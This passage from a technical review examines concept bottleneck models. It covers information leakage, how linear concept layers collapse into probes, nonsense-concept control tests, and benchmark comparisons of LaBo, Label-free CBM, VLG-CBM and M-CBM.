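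For image classifiers, a line of algebra makes the same point. Suppose each concept value is the dot product of an embedding x with a fixed vector t, as in LaBo once the embeddings have been scaled to length one. With a linear head, the score is

w₁(t₁ · x) + … + wₖ(tₖ · x) = (w₁t₁ + … + wₖtₖ) · x

The bracket on the right is a single vector, so the whole model is equivalent to a linear probe. LaBo's bird classifier scores 2,000 phrases against an embedding of 768 numbers, so the scores can preserve everything in the embedding. A head that uses only five concepts per class restricts the probe much more. The algebra doesn't apply when the features are yes-or-no answers from a language model.

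### Measuring leakage

In an earlier paper, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y before anything else is known. The mutual information I(a; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, once a is known. If c is the true value of a concept and ĉ is the value the model assigns, the leakage about the label is

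max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Suppose knowing whether a patient actually lives alone removes 5% of the uncertainty about readmission, but the model's value for "lives alone" removes 20% (invented figures). The leakage is the difference, 0.15, and this extra information must come from something else in the note. A similar score measures how much more information two concepts' assigned values give about each other than their true values do.

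The definition needs true concept values, which Label-free CBM and its relatives were designed to work without. The score can also hide leakage, because a value that measures its concept badly loses some legitimate information about the label, and this loss could offset the leaked information.

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage grows when training puts little weight on getting the concepts right, when the values are more expressive than the concepts (such as a decimal for a yes-or-no fact), and when the concept list is incomplete. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the value for tumour grade may also encode information about spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change that information too.

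Parisini and colleagues say that a model can't leak if it rounds every value to yes or no and its two parts are trained separately on true concept labels. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data.

A head fitted to true concept values cannot learn to exploit the extractor's mistakes. But Text Bottleneck Models and BC-LLM fit the head to the language model's own answers. If the language model tends to answer "no" to "Is the food good?" when a reviewer sounds angry, the head can use that answer as a measure of anger.

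### Sufficient but not minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still meet the objective.

They want each unit's value Z to satisfy I(Z; X | C) = 0, where X is the image and C is the true concept. This means that someone who already knows whether a bird has black wings should learn nothing more about the photograph from the model's value for "black wings". To encourage this, they add a penalty for the squared distance between the unit's value and a target that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All black-winged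 birds should then get about the same value, apart from random noise, so the value can encode little about the species.

To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues left some known features off the concept list and measured how much information the units still contained about them, beyond what the listed concepts explain. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary bottleneck first, then for the version with the strongest penalty.

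| Dataset | Uncertainty removed about unlisted features | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, simple objects | 28.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 100% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10, with GPT-3's concepts | 18.5% → 17.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% → 2.4% | 96.3% → 95.8% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% → 0.7% | 98.1% → 97.6% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape. Removing the leakage lowered the model's accuracy by 75 points, so about three-quarters of its original accuracy had come from leakage, even though its concept accuracy was perfect. The penalty worked on MPI3D but barely changed the leftover information on CIFAR-10, the dataset whose concepts came from a language model. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of this information is hard when the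 images are varied.

The remedy also needs concept labels during training. If a foundation model supplies them, the penalty makes each unit match that model's answer, including any mistakes. For instance, VLG-CBM's training labels partly depend on which phrases GPT-3 wrote for each species, and the penalty wouldn't remove that information.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. People rarely know every concept that matters, and they can't label them all. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and few people will use it. A leaky model can still give a partial explanation in terms that experts use, and experts' own explanations are often partial.

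He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concept list leaves out and stays separate from the component that a person changes when correcting a concept. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that penalises wrong predictions made after the program sets every listed concept to its true value, which encourages the head to use those concepts properly.

His main experiment gave the bird classifier only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3%, predicted the 22 concepts about as well, and improved more when he corrected them. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage. Two runs of the model without leakage that differed only in their random starting point had 4.5 in common. Without the new loss, the hybrid matched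 the model without leakage on only 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make corrections ineffective. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that corrections have almost no effect on some leaky models when the concept list is incomplete, but training with his loss function fixed the problem in several of them.

Comparing the five largest weights is weaker evidence that the hybrid is readable, because it ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The unnamed units presumably account for most of the 26-point gain. Responding well to correction doesn't prove that the hybrid is readable either, since Parisini and colleagues found that, in more complex designs, models with more leakage can respond better.

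Espinosa Zarlenga also says that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. That seems to confuse explaining a prediction with identifying the bird. The 22 values and their weights fully account for every prediction such a model makes, including the many wrong ones, but they don't contain enough information to identify the species.

His hybrid has one advantage over ordinary leakage. Because the extra units are separate and the head is linear, a developer could show their total contribution on its own line, as "unnamed features: +3.1". A reader would then know how much of the score was unexplained. With ordinary leakage, the same information would be hidden in a named feature such as "black wings", and the reader would credit it to the wings.

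The defence depends on what the unnamed part contains, which could be the shape of a beak or a shortcut such as the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside because all neural networks can learn them. That is a weaker reason for someone who chose a readable model to catch shortcuts. He thinks his argument is strongest for concepts that come from foundation models, because those concept lists are always incomplete and the embeddings hold far more than the lists cover. Critics can cite the same two facts in support of their objection.

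### Checking the values one at a time

Another reply is that people can check a named value against the facts, whereas a single number in an embedding has no stated meaning to check. If the model labels a patient as living alone, a nurse can ask him. A hospital can also check 200 notes to find out how often the labels are right, and drop any concept that fails, without understanding the network.

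This is a real difference from a linear probe, but checking accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on true values, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The second model had been using small differences between values that rounded to the same answer, so a person checking the "yes" and "no" answers would have found nothing wrong.

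The reply is therefore strongest when the head receives only yes-or-no answers, which a person can check. CHiLL's readmission model receives probabilities, and a person checking a value of 0.75 for "chronic illness" has no obvious correct value to compare it with. A cosine similarity is even harder to check.

Even with yes-or-no answers, an overall error rate doesn't show whether the answers reflect something other than the question asked. Suppose a model wrongly reports "lives alone" for 10% of patients. If the errors are spread equally between patients who return and patients who don't, they only add noise. If they occur mostly among patients who return, the answer also reflects something else about those patients. Checking for this requires comparing the error rates of the two groups, with enough patients in each.

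### Thermometers and radiologists

People also trust many readings they can't explain. A doctor can add a point for fever without knowing how the thermometer's circuit works. A radiologist may be unable to say exactly how she recognised an enlarged heart. Lipton notes that humans have none of the forms of transparency he describes, and that they may reach decisions by one process and explain them by another. If a risk score is readable when a radiologist supplies the value for "bone spurs", it should arguably remain readable when a network supplies the same value just as reliably.

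The comparison shows that nobody has to understand the inside of the extractor. But people trust a thermometer because someone has compared it with a reference, its error is known, and its reading depends on the patient's temperature and very little else. Almudévar and colleagues ask for this last property in a concept unit. A thermometer that also read higher for patients with a cough might predict pneumonia better, but it would measure temperature less accurately.

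CLIP's score for "small round body" has no reference to compare it with, but a model's answer to a question about a discharge note can be checked against the answers of two nurses working independently, with a third settling their disagreements.

Human readings of a feature can also leak information that its name doesn't convey. Lipton mentions reports that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. So a network may be no worse than the people it replaces, but the example also shows how a familiar name can make a bad measurement look acceptable.

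Lipton suggests another test of trust, whether a model makes mistakes on the same cases as people. If it also gets cases wrong that people find easy, keeping a person involved may always help. One network that reads every note in a hospital can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas several radiologists are less likely to all make it. A hospital that wants to treat a language model as an instrument would have to test the model's answers to each question on its own patients, and again whenever the model changes.

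## Does the accuracy come from the named concepts?

Researchers can test whether a concept bottleneck's accuracy comes from its concepts by replacing every phrase with nonsense, retraining the predictor in the same way, and comparing the two accuracies. If a bird classifier does as well with "yeoxs" as with "white chest", its accuracy doesn't come from the descriptions of birds. An explanation that cites "white chest" would then be misleading, even if its arithmetic were correct.

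A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. It means the real concepts contributed something that the nonsense didn't, but the real concepts' values may still be wrong for many photographs or carry extra information about the label.

### How two linear steps become one

Like LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM put a linear head on linear concept values, so they too are equivalent to linear probes. Write x for the embedding, G for the concept layer's weights (one row per concept) and H for the head's weights (one row per class). Leaving out constants, the scores are

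H(Gx) = (HG)x

The product HG is a single matrix that acts directly on the embedding.

In an invented example, the embedding has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the best linear probe for "bobolink" computes 3x₁ + x₂.

| Concepts | First value | Second value | Head weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black back", "striped head" | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁ | 1 and 1 | 3x₁ + x₂ |
| "yeoxs", "emperors" | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ | 3 and 4 | 3x₁ + x₂ |

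In matrix terms, (1, 1) times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0) equals (3, 1), and so does (3, 4) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The two models therefore make the same prediction for every photograph, but their explanations differ. For a photograph with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the contributions are 4 and 1 in the first model and −3 and 8 in the second, and both pairs add up to 5.

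The collapse is complete when there are at least as many independent concepts as numbers in the embedding and the head can use any weights. The head can then undo what the concept layer did and reproduce any linear probe, so the choice of names can't affect the best accuracy the model could reach.

If the head may use only one concept, the choice of concepts matters again. Assuming x₁ and x₂ vary equally and independently, the first model's best fit is 1.4 times "black back", or 2.8x₁ + 1.4x₂, which is close to the target. The second model's best fit is either x₁ − x₂ or x₂, depending on which concept it uses, and neither is close.

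Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem about the cases in between. They take a concept layer whose weights are random numbers, with no training at all, and ask how well a linear head on top of it can imitate a linear probe with weights w. For k concepts and an embedding of d numbers, the average squared error in the score is at most

λ · (1 − k/d) · |w|²

when k is less than d, and zero otherwise. Here λ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most.

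This is because the head can reproduce only the part of w that is a combination of the concepts' weight vectors. On average, k random vectors capture a share k/d of the squared length of w. With an embedding of 512 numbers, 128 random concepts therefore leave up to three quarters of λ|w|² as error, 256 leave up to half, and 512 leave none. Accuracy may fall less than these fractions imply, because a classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score.

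### Random words in 2023

Researchers had seen the effect before anyone proved the theorem. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) classified the 200 bird species from CLIP's similarity scores, using a version of CLIP with 512-number embeddings. They compared GPT-3's descriptions with strings of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random strings did as well as the descriptions. With 256 they did only a little worse, and with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply.

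Yan and colleagues also tried meaningful but similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". They did worse than random words when there were many phrases and better when there were few. That fits the algebra. Similar phrases have similar embeddings, so a long list of them adds few independent directions. The embeddings of random words point in nearly unrelated directions, so they preserve more of the image's embedding.

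They then looked for a short list of phrases that would still classify well. Their method learns a small set of vectors that separate the species well, then picks the GPT-3 phrase closest to each vector. Thirty-two phrases chosen this way gave 60.3% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for 32 random phrases from the same pool and 62.6% for LaBo with 400. So the choice of phrases matters a lot when there are few of them. But the method picks a phrase because its embedding is close to a useful vector, which doesn't guarantee that the phrase describes what the classifier uses.

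Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, found something similar in a classifier with no trained head. For each class, CLIP compares a photograph with several sentences that contain the class name and a description, such as a waffle "which has a round shape". It then picks the class with the highest average similarity. Across eight datasets, accuracy averaged 57.3% with the class name alone and 58.6% with GPT-3's descriptions. Replacing the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m", also gave 58.6%.

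The linear collapse can't explain this result, since nothing was fitted to the labels. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over several versions of the same sentence. Every sentence also included the class name, so the descriptions had little to add.

Their tests did show that wrong descriptions can reduce accuracy. Giving each class another class's list lowered the average to 55.0%, below the result with no descriptions. For birds, however, accuracy was 52.5% with either the correct or the swapped lists, so correct descriptions of each species' appearance apparently gave CLIP almost no benefit.

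### Roman law and photographs

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran the nonsense test on bottlenecks with a trained concept layer. They used ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and an ordinary image network, ResNet-50. One nonsense list came from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and included "emperors", "magistrate" and "mancipatio". The other contained 2,500 random strings of letters.

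With a linear concept layer, both lists gave accuracies above 85%, and GPT-3's phrases gave about 88%. There were more random strings than the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's embedding, which met the first condition for a complete collapse. The training penalised large and non-zero weights in the head, but evidently not enough to make accuracy depend on the names.

To address this, Tapli and colleagues make the concept extractor non-linear. It has two layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the calculation from embedding to class score no longer reduces to one matrix. They train the extractor to match the concept scores of SAIL, a vision-language model, and put a linear head on top as before.

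With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points on ImageNet100, and results varied more from run to run. This is good evidence that the choice of concepts now affects accuracy. But the model with relevant concepts scored about 85%, so the one with nonsense strings must still have scored around 60%, far above the 1% expected from guessing. A ReLU prevents the two steps from merging into one matrix, but it doesn't stop the values for nonsense strings from carrying information about the photograph. Tapli and colleagues' claim that it forces predictions to "genuinely pass through the concept space" therefore seems too strong.

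With good concepts, the non-linear extractor's accuracy also fell, from 87.96% to 82.27%. A linear probe on the same network reached 91.30%. To recover some of this loss, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, which trains the head to match the linear probe's scores as well as the correct labels. If the probe gives a photograph of a wolf a fairly high score for "husky", the head learns to do the same. The probe is not needed after training.

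Distillation raised the non-linear model's accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%. On Places365 scenes, it raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, still far below the probe's 47.33%. With distillation, the linear version reached 90.37% on ImageNet100, less than one percentage point below the probe, as expected of a model that can copy a probe almost exactly.

Distillation might also make leakage worse. The probe has access to the entire embedding, so training a head to imitate it rewards the use of any extra information in the concept values. Tapli and colleagues say that the most active concepts in their distilled models look relevant, but that researchers still need to find out whether the models encode label information outside the declared concepts. The 25-point drop is partly reassuring because it came from a distilled model. It shows that the model's predictions depend at least partly on the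 concepts, but it doesn't rule out leakage.

They also propose a way to check a list before training. The check takes the 100 highest concept scores for each photograph, converts them into shares that add up to one, and computes the entropy of the shares. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, which they take as a sign of a suitable list. The maximum for 100 concepts is about 4.61. With SAIL's scores on ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's phrases, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for the random strings.

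The measure works much less well with CLIP, the model behind LaBo and Label-free CBM. GPT-3's phrases scored 4.479 and Roman law 4.480. On the bird photographs, Roman law did slightly better than the human-written bird attributes (4.42 against 4.46). Tapli and colleagues describe the measure as reliable across vision-language models, but these figures don't support that. Retraining with nonsense takes longer, but it tests accuracy directly.

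### Limiting how many concepts count

Another remedy keeps the linear layers and restricts the head. Srivastava and colleagues measure the restriction by the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. They recommend comparing methods at the same number, usually five, because an unrestricted head can recover the embedding from almost any concept layer.

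Srivastava and colleagues used a concept layer with random weights as their control. The table gives accuracies with five effective concepts. LaBo appears only in the CLIP columns because it needs a CLIP encoder. Srivastava and colleagues fitted a sparse head to its concept scores.

| Concept layer | Birds, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | Birds, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.4% | 18.0% | 68.9% | 41.5% |
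| LaBo | 42.0% | 24.3% | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 52.9% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

On ImageNet, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM beat random weights by wide margins, so their concept layers add accuracy that random combinations don't. LaBo's margin is only about six points. On the bird images with ResNet-18, Label-free CBM did 15 points worse than random weights. This may be partly because the random layer gave the head 512 combinations, while Label-free CBM gave it only about 210 concepts.

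VLG-CBM appears to have a clear lead, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that its concept layer has learned useful meanings. However, the random-weight and random-word tests differ in whether the layer is trained. A layer with random weights has never been trained, while the layer in the random-word test learns from labels that the usual procedure produces for nonsense phrases. The random-word test therefore also shows whether the labelling itself reveals the answer.

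De Santis and colleagues ran the random-word test on VLG-CBM's bird classifier. They replaced each concept with a phrase such as "bird pizza" but assigned the phrase to the same species. The classifier nearly matched the black box's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

The cause is VLG-CBM's labelling rule, which allows a phrase to be labelled 1 only in photographs of the species it belongs to. If the detector mistakenly draws a few boxes labelled "bird pizza" in photographs of bobolinks, learning to predict "bird pizza" is almost the same as learning to recognise a bobolink.

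A limit of five concepts doesn't prevent this kind of leakage, because a single concept's value can identify the species. The limit does make it harder for the head to reconstruct the embedding from many small contributions, but it may also make a prediction that relies on leakage seem easy to check. In the bobolink example, two phrases supplied 94% of the score, and VLG-CBM can give explanations just as short when the phrases are meaningless. The value for "black V on the back" may therefore partly encode the species rather than the marking.

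De Santis and colleagues then had the detector look for every phrase in every photograph. Accuracy fell for both real and random phrases, and the real ones did slightly better when the classifier could use only a few. This procedure is fairer but needs much more computing time. They estimate about 300 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet, so they didn't run it there.

### Taking the concepts from the trained network

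De Santis and colleagues' own system, M-CBM, avoids concepts chosen in advance and starts from the features that a trained image network already uses. The system has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the network's embedding. For the birds, about 8 of 512 features were active per photograph on average.
2. GPT-4.1 receives ten photographs that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It writes a short name for the feature, and the prompt forbids class names.
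3. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 photographs drawn from across the classes.
4. A linear concept layer learns to predict these marks, and a sparse linear head learns to predict the class from the concept layer's output.

The method includes the third step because a name is only a guess about what a feature responds to. De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer on GPT-4.1's answers instead of using the autoencoder's features as the concepts. The finished model doesn't call GPT-4.1.

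They also replace the number of effective concepts with the number of contributing concepts. For a given photograph and class, they rank the concepts by the size of their contribution to the score and count how many are needed to cover 95% of the total size. The measure is the average of these counts. In the bobolink example, the two largest contributions cover 94%, so the count is three.

When there are few classes, the older measure tightly limits how many concepts a model can use in total. With seven kinds of skin lesion and five effective concepts per class, the limit is 35, even though lesions of the same kind vary a lot. Under the new measure, a class can use many concepts as long as each prediction depends on only a few.

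The table compares accuracies at five contributing concepts. In the second row, the detector checked every phrase on every photograph.

| Method | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM without the link to classes | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Black box | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

M-CBM is the most accurate of the bottlenecks on all three datasets, but it trails the black box by about three points on the birds, four on ImageNet and almost seven on the skin lesions. In MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis says, "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours". Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, M-CBM's accuracy on the skin lesions rises to 75.5%, but some of that gain may come from leakage.

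The random-word test on the bird photographs suggests that the named concepts improve accuracy only when few of them contribute. With three to five contributing concepts, M-CBM is more accurate using its real concepts than using random words, but with ten or more, the two are about equally accurate. De Santis and colleagues also say that limiting the number of contributing concepts doesn't eliminate leakage, since models with random words still do far better than chance.

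Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence that the labels matter, at least on ImageNet. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, the concept names became vaguer and fewer distinct concepts remained. Accuracy at five contributing concepts fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet, but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on the bird dataset. They suggest that the bird dataset may be more prone to leakage because separating 200 species takes less information than separating 1,000 classes. High accuracy on this dataset, one of the most widely used in the field, may therefore be weak evidence that a bottleneck relies on its named concepts.

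### Which predictors fail this test

The criticism applies most directly to LaBo. Its bird classifier uses far more phrases than its embedding has dimensions, and every phrase contributes to every species' score. Its head allows only positive weights, so it may not be able to reproduce every linear probe, but nothing in the design makes the classifier depend on what the phrases mean.

Label-free CBM is less exposed to this problem because its sparse head uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class. This limits how freely the head can combine concepts, even on ImageNet, where the model has more than twice as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions. The comparison with random weights suggests that the concepts contribute to accuracy on ImageNet but add little on the birds. VLG-CBM has an even sparser head but still fails because its labels reveal the class.

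CB-LLM, the text counterpart of Label-free CBM, needs the same test, but the algebra is exact only if there is no non-linear step between its concept layer and its head.

Koh and colleagues trained the whole non-linear network in their original bottlenecks on human labels, so the two steps don't reduce to a linear probe on a fixed embedding. The concept values in those models can still leak information.

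Text Bottleneck Models and BC-LLM avoid the linear collapse entirely because their values are answers to questions, and the wording of a question determines what the language model looks for. If "Does the note mention housing problems?" became "Does the note mention yeoxs?", the answer would presumably be "no" for every patient, and a constant value can't predict anything. BC-LLM also uses only 4 to 10 questions, far too few to reconstruct an embedding. These methods can still fail when a question reveals the label, as "overall restaurant quality" did.

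CHiLL is a less certain case because its values are probabilities. Flan-T5 might give a slightly higher probability of "yes" to a meaningless question when a note describes a very sick patient, and a linear head could use that difference. Repeating the experiment with nonsense questions would take little compute, since each hospital prediction uses only 12 questions.

The criticism doesn't apply to predictors that run without a neural network. If someone replaces "awful" with "emperors" in a CLIPPER rule, the rule matches different reviews and its accuracy changes. Aug-GAM's weights come from BERT's embeddings, but a phrase adds to the score only if it appears in the text.

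## Do the concept values mean what their names say?

Replacing the concepts with nonsense shows whether a classifier depends on its named concepts, but the values of those concepts can still be wrong. For example, a classifier can depend on the concept "wearing a necktie" and still assign it to men who aren't wearing one. Finding such errors requires comparing the concept values with labels from people.

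Debole and colleagues made the comparison in a study that first appeared in 2025 and then, in 2026, in the journal *Machine Learning*. They used three datasets with reliable concept labels:

- Shapes3D consists of computer-drawn scenes with one object each. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
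- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as "goatee" and "wearing lipstick".
- The third is the bird dataset, with its 200 species and 112 attributes.

They tested LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM against two other bottlenecks. One learned its concepts from the datasets' own labels. The other learned them from LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that answered "yes" or "no" for every concept in every training image. All five used the datasets' own concept names, so none could do badly because a language model had suggested a useless phrase. (Label-free CBM's original list for birds includes "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a mineral.)

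### How well the foundation models label images

Debole and colleagues checked the foundation models' labels before training any bottleneck on them. For an answer such as "yes", precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference "yes" labels that the model also gives. Each cell shows precision, then recall, averaged over concepts.

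| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP returns only a similarity score, so the researchers used some of the human reference labels to fit a cut-off between "yes" and "no" for each concept.

Grounding DINO's labels for the birds look good enough to replace human ones, but the scores may overstate their accuracy. Koh and colleagues set the values of the 112 bird attributes by majority vote for each species, so every bobolink has the same values, even in a photograph where a branch hides its belly. An annotator that recognises the species can therefore give the right answers without seeing the markings. LLaVA-Phi3 didn't even need to recognise the species, because Debole and colleagues' prompt began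 by naming the image's class. If the researchers kept VLG-CBM's rule of asking only about phrases for the photograph's own species, almost every box would count as correct, wherever the detector drew it.

All three annotators did badly on Shapes3D. The models must have come across colours and shapes before, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn scenes look too different from the images the models learned from. The wording may also have contributed, because the eight sizes run from "miniscule" to "enormous" and nobody who sees only one scene can know which size counts as "slightly big".

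Some CelebA attributes, such as "attractive", "big nose" and "oval face", are matters of opinion. People would disagree about these too, so part of LLaVA-Phi3's apparent error may be ordinary disagreement. Having a second group of people label the same photographs would show how much.

### Measuring the quality of concepts

Debole and colleagues then measured the values that the finished bottlenecks assign to new images. They used four measures.

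The first is concept accuracy, which is how well a value separates images that have the concept from images that don't.

The second is leakage. Parisini and colleagues define leakage with information theory, but Debole and colleagues estimate it by training small classifiers:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Take the first concept on the list and train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from its true value and one from the bottleneck's value.
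3. Record how much better the second classifier does, counting a worse result as zero.
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to the full list.
5. Average the gaps and divide by the largest average that was possible.

Each classifier gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifiers that use true values average 0.80, and those that use the bottleneck's values score 0.05 higher on average (invented figures). F1 cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible average gap is 0.20, and the leakage is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

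In a check on simulated data, random values and noisy copies of the true values scored 0.02 or less, as they should. Values with the label hidden in them scored between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on how much noise obscured it. But the measure can miss leakage in a bottleneck that predicts labels badly. It is also nearly useless on the bird data, where the majority vote gives each species its own fixed pattern of concept values. The true values then almost determine the species, so the bottleneck's values can hardly predict it better.

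The third measure, disentanglement, asks whether each value reflects one concept or a mixture. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts the true concepts from the bottleneck's values. The researchers then calculate what share Pⱼ of a value's total usefulness went to each true concept j. With k concepts, the value's score is

D = 1 + Σ Pⱼ · logₖ Pⱼ

A value that helps predict only one concept scores 1, and a value that helps equally with all of them scores 0. With 39 concepts, the score is 0.81 for a value that helps equally with two concepts and 0.37 for one that helps equally with ten. The score doesn't depend on which concept a value predicts, so a value called "goatee" would score 1 if it helped predict only lipstick.

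The fourth measure, impurity, compares the links between the bottleneck's concept values with the links between the true values. For example, people who wear lipstick are more likely to wear heavy makeup, so accurate values for the two concepts should be related. Impurity rises when the bottleneck's value for one concept predicts other concepts better or worse than the true value does. It is 0 when the links match and 1 when they are completely wrong.

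### Good labels from poor concepts

These are the results on CelebA. Higher is better in the first, second and fourth numeric columns, and lower is better for leakage and impurity.

| Bottleneck | Label F1 | Concept accuracy | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
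| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The three published methods predict gender slightly better than the bottleneck trained on human labels, but their concept scores are only about half as high. Choosing a model by gender accuracy alone would therefore favor the models with the worst concepts.

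Debole and colleagues describe their concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, but the scores are probably on a different scale. Guessing gives an ROC area of 0.5, so 0.32 would be much worse than guessing. Yet in a follow-up study with the same three methods and dataset, the team reports areas between 0.62 and 0.68, and 0.93 for the bottleneck trained on human labels. The area under a precision-recall curve would fit the earlier scores, because guessing on that scale scores the share of images that have the concept, which averages 22% on CelebA. On either scale, the published methods do better than guessing on the face images but far worse than the bottleneck trained on human labels.

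LaBo would get its disentanglement score of 0.28 if each of its values were equally useful for predicting about 14 of the 39 attributes. The score of 0.74 for human labels corresponds to between two and three attributes. Attributes such as beards and baldness occur together, which lowers every score, but that can't explain the difference between the models.

LLaVA-Phi3's leakage of 0.99 may come partly from its prompt, which included the image's class. On CelebA the class is the person's gender, so the model was given the gender before it labelled concepts such as "moustache". If it relied on gender when the photograph was unclear, the bottleneck learned to do the same. The bottleneck trained on human labels also leaked, with a score of 0.41, and "big lips" and "bald" contributed most.

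On Shapes3D, Label-free CBM detected the red pill with an F1 of 0.96, but its concept accuracy was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck trained on the true values. Label-free CBM's leakage was 0.64. In both LaBo and Label-free CBM, the value for "green object" also depended on whether the floor or wall was green or lime. CLIP seems to have detected a greenish colour somewhere in the scene without connecting it to the object.

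VLG-CBM did much better on the birds, with a concept accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for human labels. LaBo and Label-free CBM both scored 0.25, and guessing would score about 0.20 if the scale is precision-recall. Label-free CBM still named the species almost as well as the bottleneck trained on human labels (0.68 against 0.69). LaBo scored only 0.27 at naming the species, far below its published accuracy, partly because it had 112 phrases instead of 2,000 and no encoder trained on these species. Debole and colleagues suspect that longer lists help by letting through more information about the label, which fits the results with random words.

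Their abstract says that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. This holds when quality is measured by leakage, but across their 75 trained models, concept accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. A developer who can run only one check could measure concept accuracy and learn most of what those two measures would add, though detecting leakage requires a separate test.

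### Why a wrong value can produce the right label

A classifier may reach the right label despite a wrong concept value because its other values outweigh the error. If a beard and short hair already give "male" a high score, a mistake about the necktie won't change the prediction, but it will still appear in the explanation.

An extraction error can also improve the prediction. In an invented example, ten of 100 men and none of 100 women wear neckties. A rule that predicts "male" for anyone with a necktie and "female" for everyone else gets 110 of the 200 right, which is hardly better than guessing. Suppose the extractor reports neckties on 90 of the men, including the ten who wear one, and on five of the women. Applied to these reports, the same rule gets 185 right, although 85 of the 95 reported neckties don't exist.

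Training the head makes this worse, because the head learns only from the labels. It gives "necktie" a large weight because the reported neckties predict gender well. For 80 of the men, the classifier then gives the right answer, but its explanation includes a necktie that isn't there. If someone corrects the necktie value for one of those men, the prediction becomes wrong.

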